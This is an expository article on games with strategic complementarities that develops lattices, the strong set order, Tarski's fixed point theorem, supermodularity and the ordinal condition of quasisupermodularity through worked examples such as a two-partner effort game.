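# Quasisupermodularity and the single crossing property: strategic complementarities without arithmetic on payoffs

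## Games in which higher actions call for higher actions

In a game with strategic complementarities, each player wants to choose a higher action when the other players choose higher ones. Depositors at a shaky bank have more reason to withdraw their money as more of the others do. A manufacturer gains more from an interface standard once other manufacturers have adopted it, and a firm can often raise its price more profitably after its competitors have raised theirs. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) collect these cases, along with arms races, research competition and bargaining before a trial, in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*.

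The theory of games with strategic complementarities relies on the order of actions and the ranking of payoffs. Its classical conditions on payoffs, supermodularity and increasing differences, also require adding and subtracting payoffs. Two later conditions, quasisupermodularity and the single crossing property, use only the ranking of payoffs, so they apply even when the sum of two payoffs has no meaning.

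### A game between two partners

Two partners in a small firm each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Each of them receives the product of the two efforts. Efforts 0 and 1 cost nothing, while effort 2 (evenings and weekends, say) costs 1. Each partner then has these payoffs:

| Own effort | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

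A *best response* is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other action, given what the other players do. Comparing the payoffs within each column shows that the best responses are {0, 1} against effort 0, {1, 2} against effort 1, and {2} against effort 2. The set of best responses therefore rises as the other partner works harder.

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a choice of one action by each player such that every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. "Pure" means that the players do not randomise. The partners' game has three pure Nash equilibria: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The pair (1, 0) is not an equilibrium, because the second partner gets a payoff of 0 and could get 1 by choosing a different effort.

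The existence proofs all use an equivalent definition of equilibrium, based on the joint best response. This maps each list of actions, one per player, to the set of lists in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions in the original list. Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games*, defines it for any number of players, even infinitely many, and notes that the equilibria are exactly its fixed points, the lists that belong to the set they are mapped to.

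Nothing so far ensures that a fixed point exists. Suppose three players sit in a ring, each chooses 0 or 1, and each wants to do the opposite of the neighbour on the left. If the first chooses 0, the second wants 1, the third wants 0, and so the first wants 1. If the first chooses 1, the same reasoning leads the first to want 0. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. Each player's best response in this game falls when the neighbour's action rises.

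Best responses can also rise with others' actions when actions vary continuously. *Supermodular Games* (Yildiz 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, opens with a search model due to the economist Peter Diamond. Each of many people chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1 and finds a partner with probability *a*·g(*m*), where *m* is the average effort of the others and g is an increasing function. A match is worth θ and effort costs *a*²/2. The marginal gain from effort is θ·g(*m*) and the marginal cost is *a*, so the best response is *a* = θ·g(*m*) when this is at most 1, and it increases with *m*.

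### What "higher" means

Efforts of 0, 1 and 2 can be ranked from lowest to highest, but some actions can't be ranked against each other. If a firm chooses both a price and an advertising budget, raising the price and cutting the budget gives an action that is neither higher nor lower than the original. A *partial order* on a set is a relation ≤ that is reflexive (x ≤ x), transitive (x ≤ y and y ≤ z give x ≤ z) and antisymmetric (x ≤ y and y ≤ x give x = y). It may leave some pairs incomparable. A set with a partial order is a *poset*. The standard example is the plane with the coordinatewise order, in which one point lies below another if neither of its coordinates is larger. There (1, 2) lies below (3, 2), while (1, 2) and (2, 1) are incomparable.

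A *chain* is a poset in which every two elements are comparable. The real numbers form a chain, and so do the points on a rising line in the plane. The whole plane is also a chain under the dictionary order, which compares first coordinates and uses second coordinates only to break ties, so (1, 9) lies below (2, 0).

The modeller chooses the order on actions, and that choice can determine whether a game has strategic complementarities. Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race over several periods has them if a "higher" strategy means larger stocks of weapons in each period, but not if it means more investment in each period. Similarly, suppose two firms choose quantities and each wants to produce less when the other produces more. If we reverse the order for one firm, so that "higher" means a smaller output for that firm, best responses rise. Yildiz notes that this does not work with three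 or more firms. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that a modeller who may pick the order after seeing the equilibria can present most games as games of strategic complementarities, which is one reason why the label alone predicts little.

An upper bound of two points x and y in a poset is a point that lies above both. If one upper bound lies below all the others, it is the *join* of x and y, written x∨y. The *meet*, x∧y, is the greatest lower bound. In a chain, the join is the larger of the two points and the meet is the smaller. In the plane with the coordinatewise order, the join takes the larger value in each coordinate and the meet takes the smaller. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the upper left and lower right corners of a rectangle whose upper right corner, (2, 2), is their join and whose lower left corner, (1, 1), is their meet.

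A *lattice* is a poset in which every two elements have a join and a meet. The plane is a lattice. The half-plane of points whose coordinates add up to at most 1, an example from Milgrom and Roberts, is not, because it contains no point above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two elements can also lack a join because they have upper bounds but no least one. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) gives the example of the six points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) have three upper bounds, but the two lowest, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are incomparable.

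A *sublattice* is a subset of a lattice that contains the join and meet, taken in the larger lattice, of any two of its points. The four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) form a lattice on their own, in which the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 2), but they are not a sublattice of the plane because the join there is (1, 1), which is not in the set.

In a *complete lattice* every subset, finite or infinite, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. A complete lattice therefore has a lowest and a highest element, and in the existence argument a search for equilibria can start from these. The unit square with its edges is complete, and so is every finite lattice. The open interval between 0 and 1 is a lattice but is not complete, since no point in it lies above all the rest.

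### Comparing sets of best responses

When several actions tie for best, a player has a set of best responses, and comparing such sets requires a careful definition of "higher." Suppose a third partner draws a fixed salary and is indifferent among all efforts whatever the others do. This partner's set of best responses is always {0, 1, 2}. Since this set does not fall, a sensible order should rank it weakly below itself. A rule requiring every element of the lower set to lie weakly below every element of the higher set fails this test, because 2 is greater than 0.

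A looser rule, the weak set order, requires only that each element of the lower set have an element at least as high in the higher set, and that each element of the higher set have an element at least as low in the lower set. Che and colleagues use it to extend the theory beyond lattices. It counts {0, 1, 2} as below itself, but it also counts {0, 1, 2} as below {0, 2}, where effort 1 has dropped out while the lower effort 0 has stayed.

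The standard choice, the *strong set order*, lies between the two. A set A is below a set B in this order if, for every a in A and every b in B, the meet a∧b is in A and the join a∨b is in B. For numbers, the condition matters only when a is larger than b, and then it requires b to be in A and a to be in B. So if 2 is a best response to a lazy partner and 0 is a best response to a busy one, the order requires both to be best responses to both partners. The sets {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {2} from the partners' game satisfy the condition. Yildiz gives a less obvious failure, in which {1, 2, 3, 4} is not above {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5} even though each number in the first set exceeds its counterpart in the second. The join of 1 from the first set and 1.5 from the second is 1.5, which would have to be in the first set but is not.

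In the strong set order, the bottom edge of the unit square is below the top edge. For example, the points (1, 0) on the bottom and (0, 1) on the top are incomparable, but their meet (0, 0) is on the bottom edge and their join (1, 1) is on the top. The sets {(1, 0)} and {(0, 1)} are not ordered, because they contain neither the meet nor the join. A set is below itself in this order exactly when it is a sublattice.

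The definition implies that the greatest and least elements rise with the sets, and the existence argument relies on this. Suppose A is below B, a is the greatest element of A and b is the greatest element of B. The join a∨b belongs to B, so a∨b ≤ b and therefore a ≤ b. The same reasoning applies to the least elements.

### Tarski's fixed point theorem

A function f from a poset to itself is *increasing* if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point (a point x with f(x) = x) and that the fixed points form a complete lattice, so there is a greatest fixed point and a least one.

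To prove that a fixed point exists, let u be the join of all points x with x ≤ f(x), which exists because the lattice is complete. Each such x satisfies x ≤ u, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) because f is increasing. Thus f(u) is an upper bound of these points, and since u is their least upper bound, u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is also one of these points and f(u) ≤ u. Hence u = f(u). Every fixed point x satisfies x ≤ f(x), so u is the greatest fixed point. The same argument with the order reversed gives the least.

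The argument does not use distance, convexity or continuity. The graph of an increasing function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. The graph can jump only upwards, so it must touch the diagonal to get from one side to the other. A decreasing function can jump down past the diagonal. For example, if f(x) is 1 for x up to one half and 0 beyond, f has no fixed point. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* makes the same point for games, where decreasing best responses may leave no equilibrium, as with the three people in the ring.

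Suppose each player in a game has finitely many actions, which form a lattice, and each player's set of best responses rises in the strong set order when the others' actions rise. Each set of best responses is then a sublattice, so it has a greatest element. If every player answers with the greatest best response, the result is an increasing function on lists of actions. By Tarski's theorem this function has a fixed point, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. In the partners' game, the greatest best responses to 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 2, so partners who start from (0, 0) move to (1, 1), then to (2, 2), and stop. The least best responses are 0, 1 and 2, so partners who start from (0, 0) and use these stay there. These two pairs, (2, 2) and (0, 0), are the highest and lowest equilibria of the game.

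When a player has infinitely many actions, a weak form of continuity in the player's own action is enough to ensure that a best response exists and that there is a greatest one. Best responses may still jump as the others' actions increase, provided that they jump upwards.

### From Topkis to Milgrom and Shannon

Tarski found the theorem in 1939, after proving a version for families of sets with Bronisław Knaster in 1927. The operations researcher Donald Topkis brought it into game theory. He developed the optimisation of supermodular functions in 1978, and in 1979 he introduced supermodular games and showed that they have a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium. Xavier Vives brought the approach into economics in work from 1985 to 1990, mainly on competition between firms. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990 that the same two equilibria also bound what players can do under much weaker assumptions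 about how they reason or learn. Yu credits the introduction of the quasisupermodular game to Chris Shannon's 1990 working paper, *An ordinal theory of games with strategic complementarities*, and to Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994). *Monotone Comparative Statics* gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions of an optimisation problem to rise with its parameters.

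Pure equilibria depend only on how players rank their payoffs, yet the older theory's conditions for them involved sums and differences of payoffs. The ordinal theory removed this mismatch. If we replace the numbers −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the partners' table with the school grades E, D, C, B and A, every column keeps its ranking, so the best responses and the three equilibria stay the same. But supermodularity compares sums of payoffs and increasing differences compares gains, and grades can't be added or subtracted. Milgrom and Roberts had already noticed the mismatch, calling supermodularity "a cardinal concept" and their own analysis "entirely ordinal in character". Their example was a patent race that becomes a supermodular game only after one takes the logarithm of every payoff, which leaves each player's ranking of outcomes unchanged.

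## Supermodularity and increasing differences, and the arithmetic they use

In the partners' game, moving from effort 1 to effort 2 changes a partner's payoff by −1 if the other partner does nothing, by 0 if the other chooses effort 1, and by 1 if the other chooses effort 2. The gain from working harder rises with the other's effort. *Increasing differences* turns this into a general requirement. Write f(x, t) for a player's payoff, where x is the player's own action and t is anything outside the player's control, usually the actions of the others. Then f has increasing differences in x and t if, whenever x′ is higher than x and t′ is higher than t,

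f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

Each side is the gain from switching from x to x′, at the high t on the left and the low t on the right. The gain may be negative, like the −1 above, but it must not fall as t rises.

*Supermodularity* concerns actions with several parts, such as a price together with an advertising budget. A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

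f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x∧y) + f(x∨y).

Rearranging the inequality gives the equivalent form f(x∨y) − f(y) ≥ f(x) − f(x∧y). In the plane, x and y are two opposite corners of a rectangle, and the condition says that moving right along the top edge gains at least as much as moving right along the bottom edge. Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, uses the economist Paul Samuelson's example of tea and lemon, which are complements because the benefit of adding both exceeds the sum of the benefits of adding each alone.

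If x and y are comparable, the two sides of the inequality contain the same two payoffs, so the condition holds automatically. Every function on a chain is therefore supermodular, and the condition doesn't restrict the payoff of a partner who chooses a single number. On a product of two chains, supermodularity in the pair (x, t) is equivalent to increasing differences in x and t. With more dimensions the two conditions differ. The standard assumption for games is supermodularity in the player's own action and increasing differences between that action and everything else, which is weaker than supermodularity in all the variables together. For instance, if t has two components, the standard assumption doesn't restrict how they interact with each other, because the player chooses neither.

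Increasing differences alone would not be enough when an action has several parts. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, gives the example of a player who chooses x and y to maximise

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

A rise in t increases the marginal payoffs of both x and y, so the function has increasing differences between the pair (x, y) and t. But for t between 2/5 and 4 the best choices are x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6, so y falls as t rises. The term −(x + y)² makes x and y substitutes, and t raises the marginal payoff of x three times as fast as that of y, so the increase in x crowds out y. This could not happen if the function were also supermodular in (x, y).

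### The cross-derivative test

Milgrom and Roberts attribute to Topkis an easy check for smooth functions. Suppose f is twice continuously differentiable on an open set containing a box in n-dimensional space. Then f is supermodular on the box exactly when ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 at every point of the box for every i ≠ j. For increasing differences in (x, t), the inequality need only hold for pairs of one component of x and one component of t.

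With one x and one t, the reason is that the quantity

f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) − f(x′, t) + f(x, t)

equals the integral of ∂²f/∂x∂t over the rectangle with these four corners. If the derivative is never negative, neither is the integral. If the derivative is negative at some point, continuity makes it negative on a small rectangle around that point, and the inequality fails there.

The test places no condition on the second derivative in any single variable, so f need not be concave. Terms that depend on only one of the two variables also drop out. In Diamond's search model the payoff is θ·a·g(m) − a²/2, and the cross-derivative in a and m is θ·g′(m), which the cost of effort doesn't affect. Sarver applies the same idea to a monopolist with revenue P(x)x and cost C(x, t). The cross-derivative of profit is −∂²C/∂x∂t, so output rises with t if t lowers marginal cost, whatever the demand curve.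 The textbook method, which differentiates the first-order condition, requires profit to be concave and so must restrict demand as well.

All of these conditions require more of payoffs than the definition of a best response does:

| To check | One must compute | One must compare |
|---|---|---|
| A best response | nothing | payoffs within one column |
| Increasing differences | two subtractions | two gains that start from different payoffs |
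| Supermodularity | two additions | two sums |
| The cross-derivative test | subtractions, divisions and limits | one number with zero |

The sum and difference forms are equivalent for real numbers, because adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it. They are not quite equivalent in Milgrom and Roberts's framework, which allows a payoff of −∞. Adding a finite number to −∞ gives −∞, so the inequality with sums is still defined, but −∞ minus −∞ is undefined.

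### One ranking, three answers

Suppose two players choose x and y from {0, 1} and each receives (x + 1)(y + 1). The payoff is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and 4 if both do. We can relabel these payoffs in two ways, as 0, 3 and 4 or as their base-2 logarithms.

| Values for 1, 2, 4 | Gain from raising x when y = 0 | Gain from raising x when y = 1 | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
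| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | increasing |
| 0, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | decreasing |
| 0, 1, 2 (logarithms) | 1 | 1 | constant |

Since x and y each lie in a chain, the first row is also supermodular (2 + 2 is less than 1 + 4) and the second is not (3 + 3 is more than 0 + 4). This difference does not affect the players' choices, because in every row each player does strictly better with 1 than with 0 whatever the other does, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium.

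Modellers can use such a relabelling, as with the patent race, to obtain increasing differences where the original payoffs lack them. Sarver considers a firm that sells p^(−α) units at price p, with a constant cost c per unit. Here α is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. Profit has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α. But the logarithm of profit, −α·log p + log(p − c), has the negative cross-derivative −1/p, so the best price falls as demand becomes more elastic. Milgrom and Roberts also take logarithms to bring price competition between several firms into their theory, whenever each firm's elasticity of demand falls as its competitors raise their prices. This covers linear and logit demand, among other standard forms.

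The relabelling can differ from column to column, as long as it doesn't depend on the player's own action. A monopolist who sells q units to each of N identical customers earns NqP(q) − C(Nq). Dividing by N leaves the best q unchanged and gives qP(q) − C(Nq)/N, with cross-derivative −q·C″(Nq). The best quantity per customer therefore rises with N if the cost function is concave and falls if it is convex. Dividing by q, the monopolist's own action, would change which q is best.

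Interest in avoiding such arithmetic predates the theory of complementarities. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, Shapley states a general preference for results that do not need "the full linear structure of the real numbers". Most of the theorems there still hold under any relabelling of payoffs that preserves their order. One concerns the table of what one player wins from the other in a zero-sum game. If every table formed from two of its rows and two of its columns has a saddlepoint, an entry that is smallest in its row and largest in its column, then so does the whole table. The theorem involves only rankings, but Shapley's proof uses the value of the game, a number that players generally reach only by randomising. Shapley also works with "order matrices", which retain only the comparisons within a row or a column. Players make these comparisons when looking for best responses, but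 increasing differences requires others. However, Shapley disclaims any interest in "ordinal" utility as such, and presents the results as ordinal properties of payoffs that are still cardinal.

### Which sets of values allow the arithmetic

Yu writes in *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* that supermodularity and increasing differences "rely essentially on the additive group structure" of the real numbers. An *abelian group* is a set with an associative and commutative addition, a zero, and a negative for every element, so one can always subtract. An *ordered abelian group* also has a total order that addition preserves: if a ≤ b, then a + c ≤ b + c for every c. The definitions need these properties because subtraction defines gains, the total order makes any two gains comparable, and the preservation of order under addition makes the inequality with sums equivalent to the inequality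 with differences.

They are also enough for the theorem that makes the conditions useful. Topkis's theorem says that if f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and t, the set of best choices of x rises with t in the strong set order. Let x be a best choice at t and x′ a best choice at a higher t′. Sarver's version of the proof is a single chain of inequalities:

0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x∧x′, t) ≤ f(x∨x′, t) − f(x′, t) ≤ f(x∨x′, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≤ 0.

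The first inequality holds because x is best at t, the second by supermodularity, the third by increasing differences, and the last because x′ is best at t′. All the differences are therefore zero, so x∧x′ is also best at t and x∨x′ is also best at t′. The argument does not require the payoffs to be real numbers.

The inequality with sums needs only an addition, not a full group, and any chain has an operation a little like addition, namely taking the larger of two values. This operation respects the order in the weak sense, but the conclusion of Topkis's theorem can fail with it. Suppose f is 2 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (1, 1). With "larger of" in place of "plus", f passes the test for supermodularity, since the larger of f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) is 2 and so is the larger of f(0, 0) and f(1, 1). Yet the set of best points contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their join. The conclusion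 fails because the operation lacks cancellation, the step from a + c ≤ b + c back to a ≤ b. If an addition on a chain does respect the order and allow cancellation, one can supply the missing negatives, as when building the integers from the natural numbers, and the result is an ordered abelian group.

A chain can have more than one addition that respects its order. For example, the positive real numbers form an ordered abelian group under multiplication, with 1 as the zero and division as subtraction. Increasing differences then compares proportional gains. For the payoffs 1, 2 and 4 these are constant, as they were with logarithms, because each player who switches to 1 doubles the payoff. Under ordinary addition, the gains increase from 1 to 2. More generally, if φ is any strictly increasing map of the real line onto itself, one can define a new sum of a and b as the number that φ sends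 to φ(a) + φ(b). This addition also respects the usual order.

The values don't have to be real numbers either. Pairs of real numbers in dictionary order form an ordered abelian group if we add them coordinate by coordinate. Suppose two hospitals decide whether to join a shared emergency service, and each ranks outcomes by lives saved and uses money only to break ties. A hospital that stays out gets (0, 0). Joining alone saves nobody and costs 3 million, which gives (0, −3). If both join, each saves ten lives and pays 5 million, which gives (10, −5). The gain from joining is (0, −3) if the other hospital stays out and (10, −5) if it joins. The second pair is higher, so the payoffs have increasing differences. There are two equilibria, one with both hospitals in and one with both out.

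No map into the real numbers preserves the dictionary order of the plane, so the usual theory doesn't cover these payoffs. There is a simpler proof that no map preserves both the order and the addition. *Actions, length functions, and non-archemedian words* (2012), a study of group actions, notes that an ordered abelian group fits inside the reals, with its order and addition preserved, exactly when it is *archimedean*: for every a above zero and every b, some multiple of a exceeds b. The plane fails this test because no multiple of (0, 1) exceeds (1, 0), which in the example means that no sum of money is worth a life.

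Every ordered abelian group resembles one of these two cases. A theorem of Hans Hahn, stated in *Stably Embedded Pairs of Ordered Abelian Groups* (2023), implies that each one embeds in a group of lists of real numbers in dictionary order. The lists may be infinitely long, provided that any two different lists have a first place where they differ.

Supermodularity can also be defined when the order on values need not rank every pair. Dziewulski and Quah (2016), in *Supermodular value functions and supermodular correspondences*, define it for values in an ordered vector space, where addition and multiplication by non-negative numbers must preserve the order. Their main examples are vectors of goods and probability distributions. The difference between two distributions is not a distribution, but it lies in a larger space of positive and negative weights where the arithmetic is defined. They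 use the definition to study a firm that can turn its inputs into various bundles of outputs. If their condition holds for the bundles, the firm's maximum revenue is a supermodular function of its inputs at any non-negative output prices.

Many chains have no addition that would make them an ordered abelian group. Suppose a chain has a top value m and a value c below it. If the chain were an ordered abelian group, m − c would be above zero, so m + (m − c) would be above m, which is impossible. So no addition works for the school grades from E to A, any other finite chain with two or more values, or the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Without its endpoints, the interval can be an ordered abelian group, since one can convert each number p to log(p/(1 − p)), add, and convert back.

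There may be no way to make a chain into an ordered group, even if it has no top or bottom. In an ordered group, adding a suitable amount takes any value to any other and preserves the order, so if one value has an immediate successor, every value does. This fails for the chain made up of the integers up to 0 followed by all the positive real numbers, because −1 has the immediate successor 0 but 1 has none.

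### Placing a chain inside a group

A chain that is not a group can still be embedded in one, where sums and differences of its elements can fall outside the chain. Schools do this when they count an A as 4 and a B as 3 to compute grade point averages. These numbers are a convention, but one might hope that each chain has a natural group that determines which gains are larger without such a choice.

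Every chain can be embedded in an ordered abelian group. The group consists of formal integer combinations of the levels, such as 3a − 2b + d, with only finitely many non-zero coefficients, added coefficient by coefficient. A combination is positive if the largest level with a non-zero coefficient has a positive coefficient, and one combination is higher than another if the first minus the second is positive. The levels keep their original order, since b − a is positive whenever b is above a.

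Now take three levels a, b and d in rising order, and compare the step from b to d with the step from a to b. The difference between the two steps is

(d − b) − (b − a) = d − 2b + a.

The largest level here is d, and its coefficient is 1, so the upper step is bigger than the lower step. The upper step is also bigger than a thousand copies of the lower step.

But an equally good construction gives the opposite answer. Represent each level c by −c, and let the smallest level with a non-zero coefficient determine the sign. *Stably Embedded Pairs of Ordered Abelian Groups* defines its lexicographic sums with this rule, while *Actions, length functions, and non-archemedian words* lets the last coordinate decide, as in the first construction. The levels again keep their order: the step from a up to b is now (−b) − (−a) = a − b, and the smallest level in it, a, has a positive coefficient. The step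 from b to d is b − d. Subtracting the lower step from the upper one gives

(b − d) − (a − b) = −a + 2b − d,

in which the smallest level, a, has coefficient −1. The upper step is now the smaller of the two.

If a, b and d are the three levels of (x + 1)(y + 1), the payoffs therefore have increasing differences in the first group and decreasing differences in the second. Mapping the levels to the integers 0, 1 and 2 makes the differences constant. The chain has the same order in all three groups, so its order gives no reason to prefer one group to another.

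A more cautious approach would keep only the comparisons that hold in every group containing the chain. The supermodular inequality f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x∧y) + f(x∨y) holds in every such group exactly when max{f(x), f(y)} ≤ max{f(x∧y), f(x∨y)} and min{f(x), f(y)} ≤ min{f(x∧y), f(x∨y)}. If both conditions hold, adding them gives the inequality in any group. If the condition on the maxima fails, the first construction violates the inequality, because the largest level determines the comparison there. If the condition on the minima fails, the second construction violates it. The inequality therefore holds in every group if it holds in these two constructions.

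Some payoffs pass this test. In the partners' game with school grades, moving from effort 1 to effort 2 changes a partner's grade from D to E against an idle partner and from B to A against one who chooses effort 2. Since A is above B and D is above E, D + A is larger than E + B for any numbers that preserve the grades' order. But (x + 1)(y + 1) fails because its lowest value is below both middle ones. Each player's best response in that game is always 1 and so never falls, so the test excludes games that have everything the existence argument needs.

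The sign of a single difference is still the same in all the groups, since b − a is positive exactly when b is above a. Topkis's chain of inequalities uses only these signs. It starts with a nonnegative gain and ends with a nonpositive one, and in between it requires only that nonnegative gains stay nonnegative and positive gains stay positive.

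## Quasisupermodularity

Let f be a function from a lattice to a chain. It is *quasisupermodular* if, for all x and y in the lattice,

- f(x) ≥ f(x∧y) implies f(x∨y) ≥ f(y) (the weak clause), and
- f(x) > f(x∧y) implies f(x∨y) > f(y) (the strict clause).

Like supermodularity, quasisupermodularity compares the gain from moving from x∧y to x with the gain from moving from y to x∨y, but it uses only the signs of these gains, not their sizes. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, combines the two clauses of the definition by requiring the sign of the second gain (−1, 0 or 1) to be at least the sign of the first. When payoffs can't be subtracted, a positive gain means that the payoff is higher after the move.

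Milgrom and Shannon named the condition. Li Calzi (1990), in *Generalized symmetric supermodular functions*, independently arrived at its contrapositive form, "the downgrading property", under which f(x) ≥ f(x∨y) implies f(x∧y) ≥ f(y), and the same holds with > in both places. For example, the weak clause of quasisupermodularity is equivalent to "f(y) > f(x∨y) implies f(x∧y) > f(x)". This equivalence relies on payoffs forming a chain, where "not at least as high" means "lower".

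### The two clauses on four points

Suppose a student decides whether to attend lectures and whether to do the problem sets, and cares only about the grade, from E up to A. The four possible choices form a lattice, in which doing neither is the meet of "lectures only" and "problem sets only" and doing both is their join. What lectures do to the grade may depend on whether the student also does the problem sets:

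| Lectures without problem sets | Lectures lower the grade with problem sets | Lectures make no difference with problem sets | Lectures raise the grade with problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower the grade | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| make no difference | weak clause fails | allowed | allowed |
| raise the grade | both clauses fail | strict clause fails | allowed |

The same table applies with lectures and problem sets exchanged.

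The weak clause can fail while the strict clause holds. Suppose the student gets a B for doing neither activity, a B for doing only one, and a C for doing both, because doing both is exhausting. Lectures alone don't lower the grade, but adding them to problem sets does, so the weak clause fails. The strict clause holds because neither activity alone raises the grade above a B.

Now suppose the student gets a C for doing neither and a B in the other three cases. Each activity helps only a student who skips the other, so the two are substitutes. The weak clause holds, since neither activity lowers the grade, but the strict clause fails.

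In both cases the set of best choices is not a sublattice. The exhausted student's best choices are doing neither, lectures only and problem sets only. The join of the last two, doing both, is missing. The other student's best choices are lectures only, problem sets only and doing both. The meet of the first two, doing neither, is missing.

If both clauses hold, the set of maximisers is a sublattice. Let x and y be maximisers with payoff m. Since f(x) ≥ f(x∧y), the weak clause gives f(x∨y) ≥ f(y) = m, so the join is also a maximiser. If the meet were not a maximiser, we would have f(x) > f(x∧y), and the strict clause would give f(x∨y) > f(y) = m, which is impossible. Li Calzi states the result for each clause separately, and Kukushkin calls the weak clause "join quasisupermodularity" and the strict clause "meet quasisupermodularity". The existence argument for finite games uses the sublattice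 property to show that each player has a greatest best response.

Li Calzi also shows that quasisupermodularity survives when we optimise over some of the choices and keep the rest. Suppose the student also chooses an amount of sleep a, and let F(x) be the best grade available with activities x. If the grade f(x, a) is quasisupermodular in all the choices together, then F is quasisupermodular. When the best amount of sleep always exists, the proof needs only rankings. Let a be the best amount for x and b the best amount for y. If F(x) ≥ F(x∧y), then

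f(x, a) = F(x) ≥ F(x∧y) ≥ f(x∧y, a∧b).

Applying the weak clause for f to the points (x, a) and (y, b) gives f(x∨y, a∨b) ≥ f(y, b) = F(y), and F(x∨y) is at least f(x∨y, a∨b). The strict clause follows in the same way.

### Supermodular functions, relabelled payoffs and chains

Every supermodular function is quasisupermodular. Supermodularity means that f(x∨y) − f(y) ≥ f(x) − f(x∧y). If the right side is nonnegative, so is the left, and if the right side is positive, so is the left. The argument works for payoffs in any ordered abelian group.

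Strictly increasing transformations preserve quasisupermodularity. Both clauses of the definition only compare payoffs, and a strictly increasing map φ from one chain to another leaves each comparison unchanged. So f is quasisupermodular exactly when φ(f) is. Payoffs that become supermodular after taking logarithms, as in Milgrom and Roberts's patent race, are therefore quasisupermodular. The map must be strictly increasing, because giving two different payoffs the same value can destroy the property. For example, a student's grades are quasisupermodular if the student gets a D for doing neither of two activities, a C for doing either one and a B for doing both. If the school reports only pass or fail and C is the pass mark, the student passes with one activity or both, and the strict clause fails. The sum of two quasisupermodular functions also need not be quasisupermodular, as Yu shows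 with an example on a four-point lattice.

If the action set is a chain, every function is quasisupermodular. When x ≤ y, we have x∧y = x and x∨y = y, so the premise and conclusion of each clause both compare a payoff with itself. When x ≥ y, we have x∧y = y and x∨y = x, so each clause has the same premise and conclusion. The condition therefore restricts only incomparable pairs, and a chain has none. If a player chooses only a price, an effort level or a quantity, the player's payoff is always quasisupermodular in that choice.

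### Is it supermodularity in other numbers?

Any payoff that a relabelling makes supermodular is quasisupermodular. On a four-point lattice the converse also holds, so there the new condition only saves us from having to find the relabelling.

Let x and y be the two incomparable points. We need to assign the four payoffs numbers that keep their ranking and satisfy f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x∧y) + f(x∨y). If the highest payoff occurs only at the meet or the join, we can raise its number until the inequality holds. If the lowest occurs only at x or y, we can lower its number until the inequality holds.

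In the remaining case, the highest payoff occurs at x or y, say at x, and the lowest occurs at the meet or the join. Since f(x) ≥ f(x∧y), the weak clause gives f(x∨y) ≥ f(y). Since f(x∨y) ≤ f(x), the strict clause with x and y exchanged gives f(y) ≤ f(x∧y). So f(y) is also the lowest payoff and equals f(x∨y) or f(x∧y). If f(y) = f(x∨y), then f(x) = f(x∧y) by the strict clause. If f(y) = f(x∧y), then f(x∨y) = f(x) by the weak clause with x and y exchanged. Either way, both sides of the inequality contain the same two payoffs, so it holds whatever numbers are assigned to them.

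Chambers and Echenique (2009), in *Supermodularity and preferences*, extend the equivalence to all finite lattices if preferences are weakly monotone. The exact statement, in their working paper *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (2006), is that a binary relation on a finite lattice has a weakly increasing and quasisupermodular representation if and only if it has a weakly increasing and supermodular one. A *representation* assigns a number to each element so that preferred elements get higher numbers, and it is *weakly increasing* if a higher element never gets a lower number. The theorem also holds with "decreasing" in place of "increasing".

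A short proof starts from a weakly increasing and quasisupermodular representation, ranks its values from lowest to highest, and replaces the k-th value by 2ᵏ, which preserves the ranking. For incomparable x and y, the join is at least as good as each. If it is strictly better than both, its new value is at least twice each of theirs, and so at least their sum, and the supermodular inequality holds. Otherwise the join ties with one of them, say y. The strict clause then implies that x is no better than x∧y, and since the representation is weakly increasing, the two tie. The inequality therefore holds with equality.

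Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang (2018), in *Infinite Supermodularity and Preferences*, strengthen the conclusion. Under the same assumptions, some representation satisfies the inclusion–exclusion inequalities for any number of elements, not just the supermodular inequality for two. One of their examples is a lattice with a bottom, a top and three incomparable elements between them. The values 0 at the bottom, 1 at each middle element and 2 at the top are supermodular, but the inequality for three elements requires a top value of at least 3. Raising the top value to 3 satisfies this inequality without changing the ranking.

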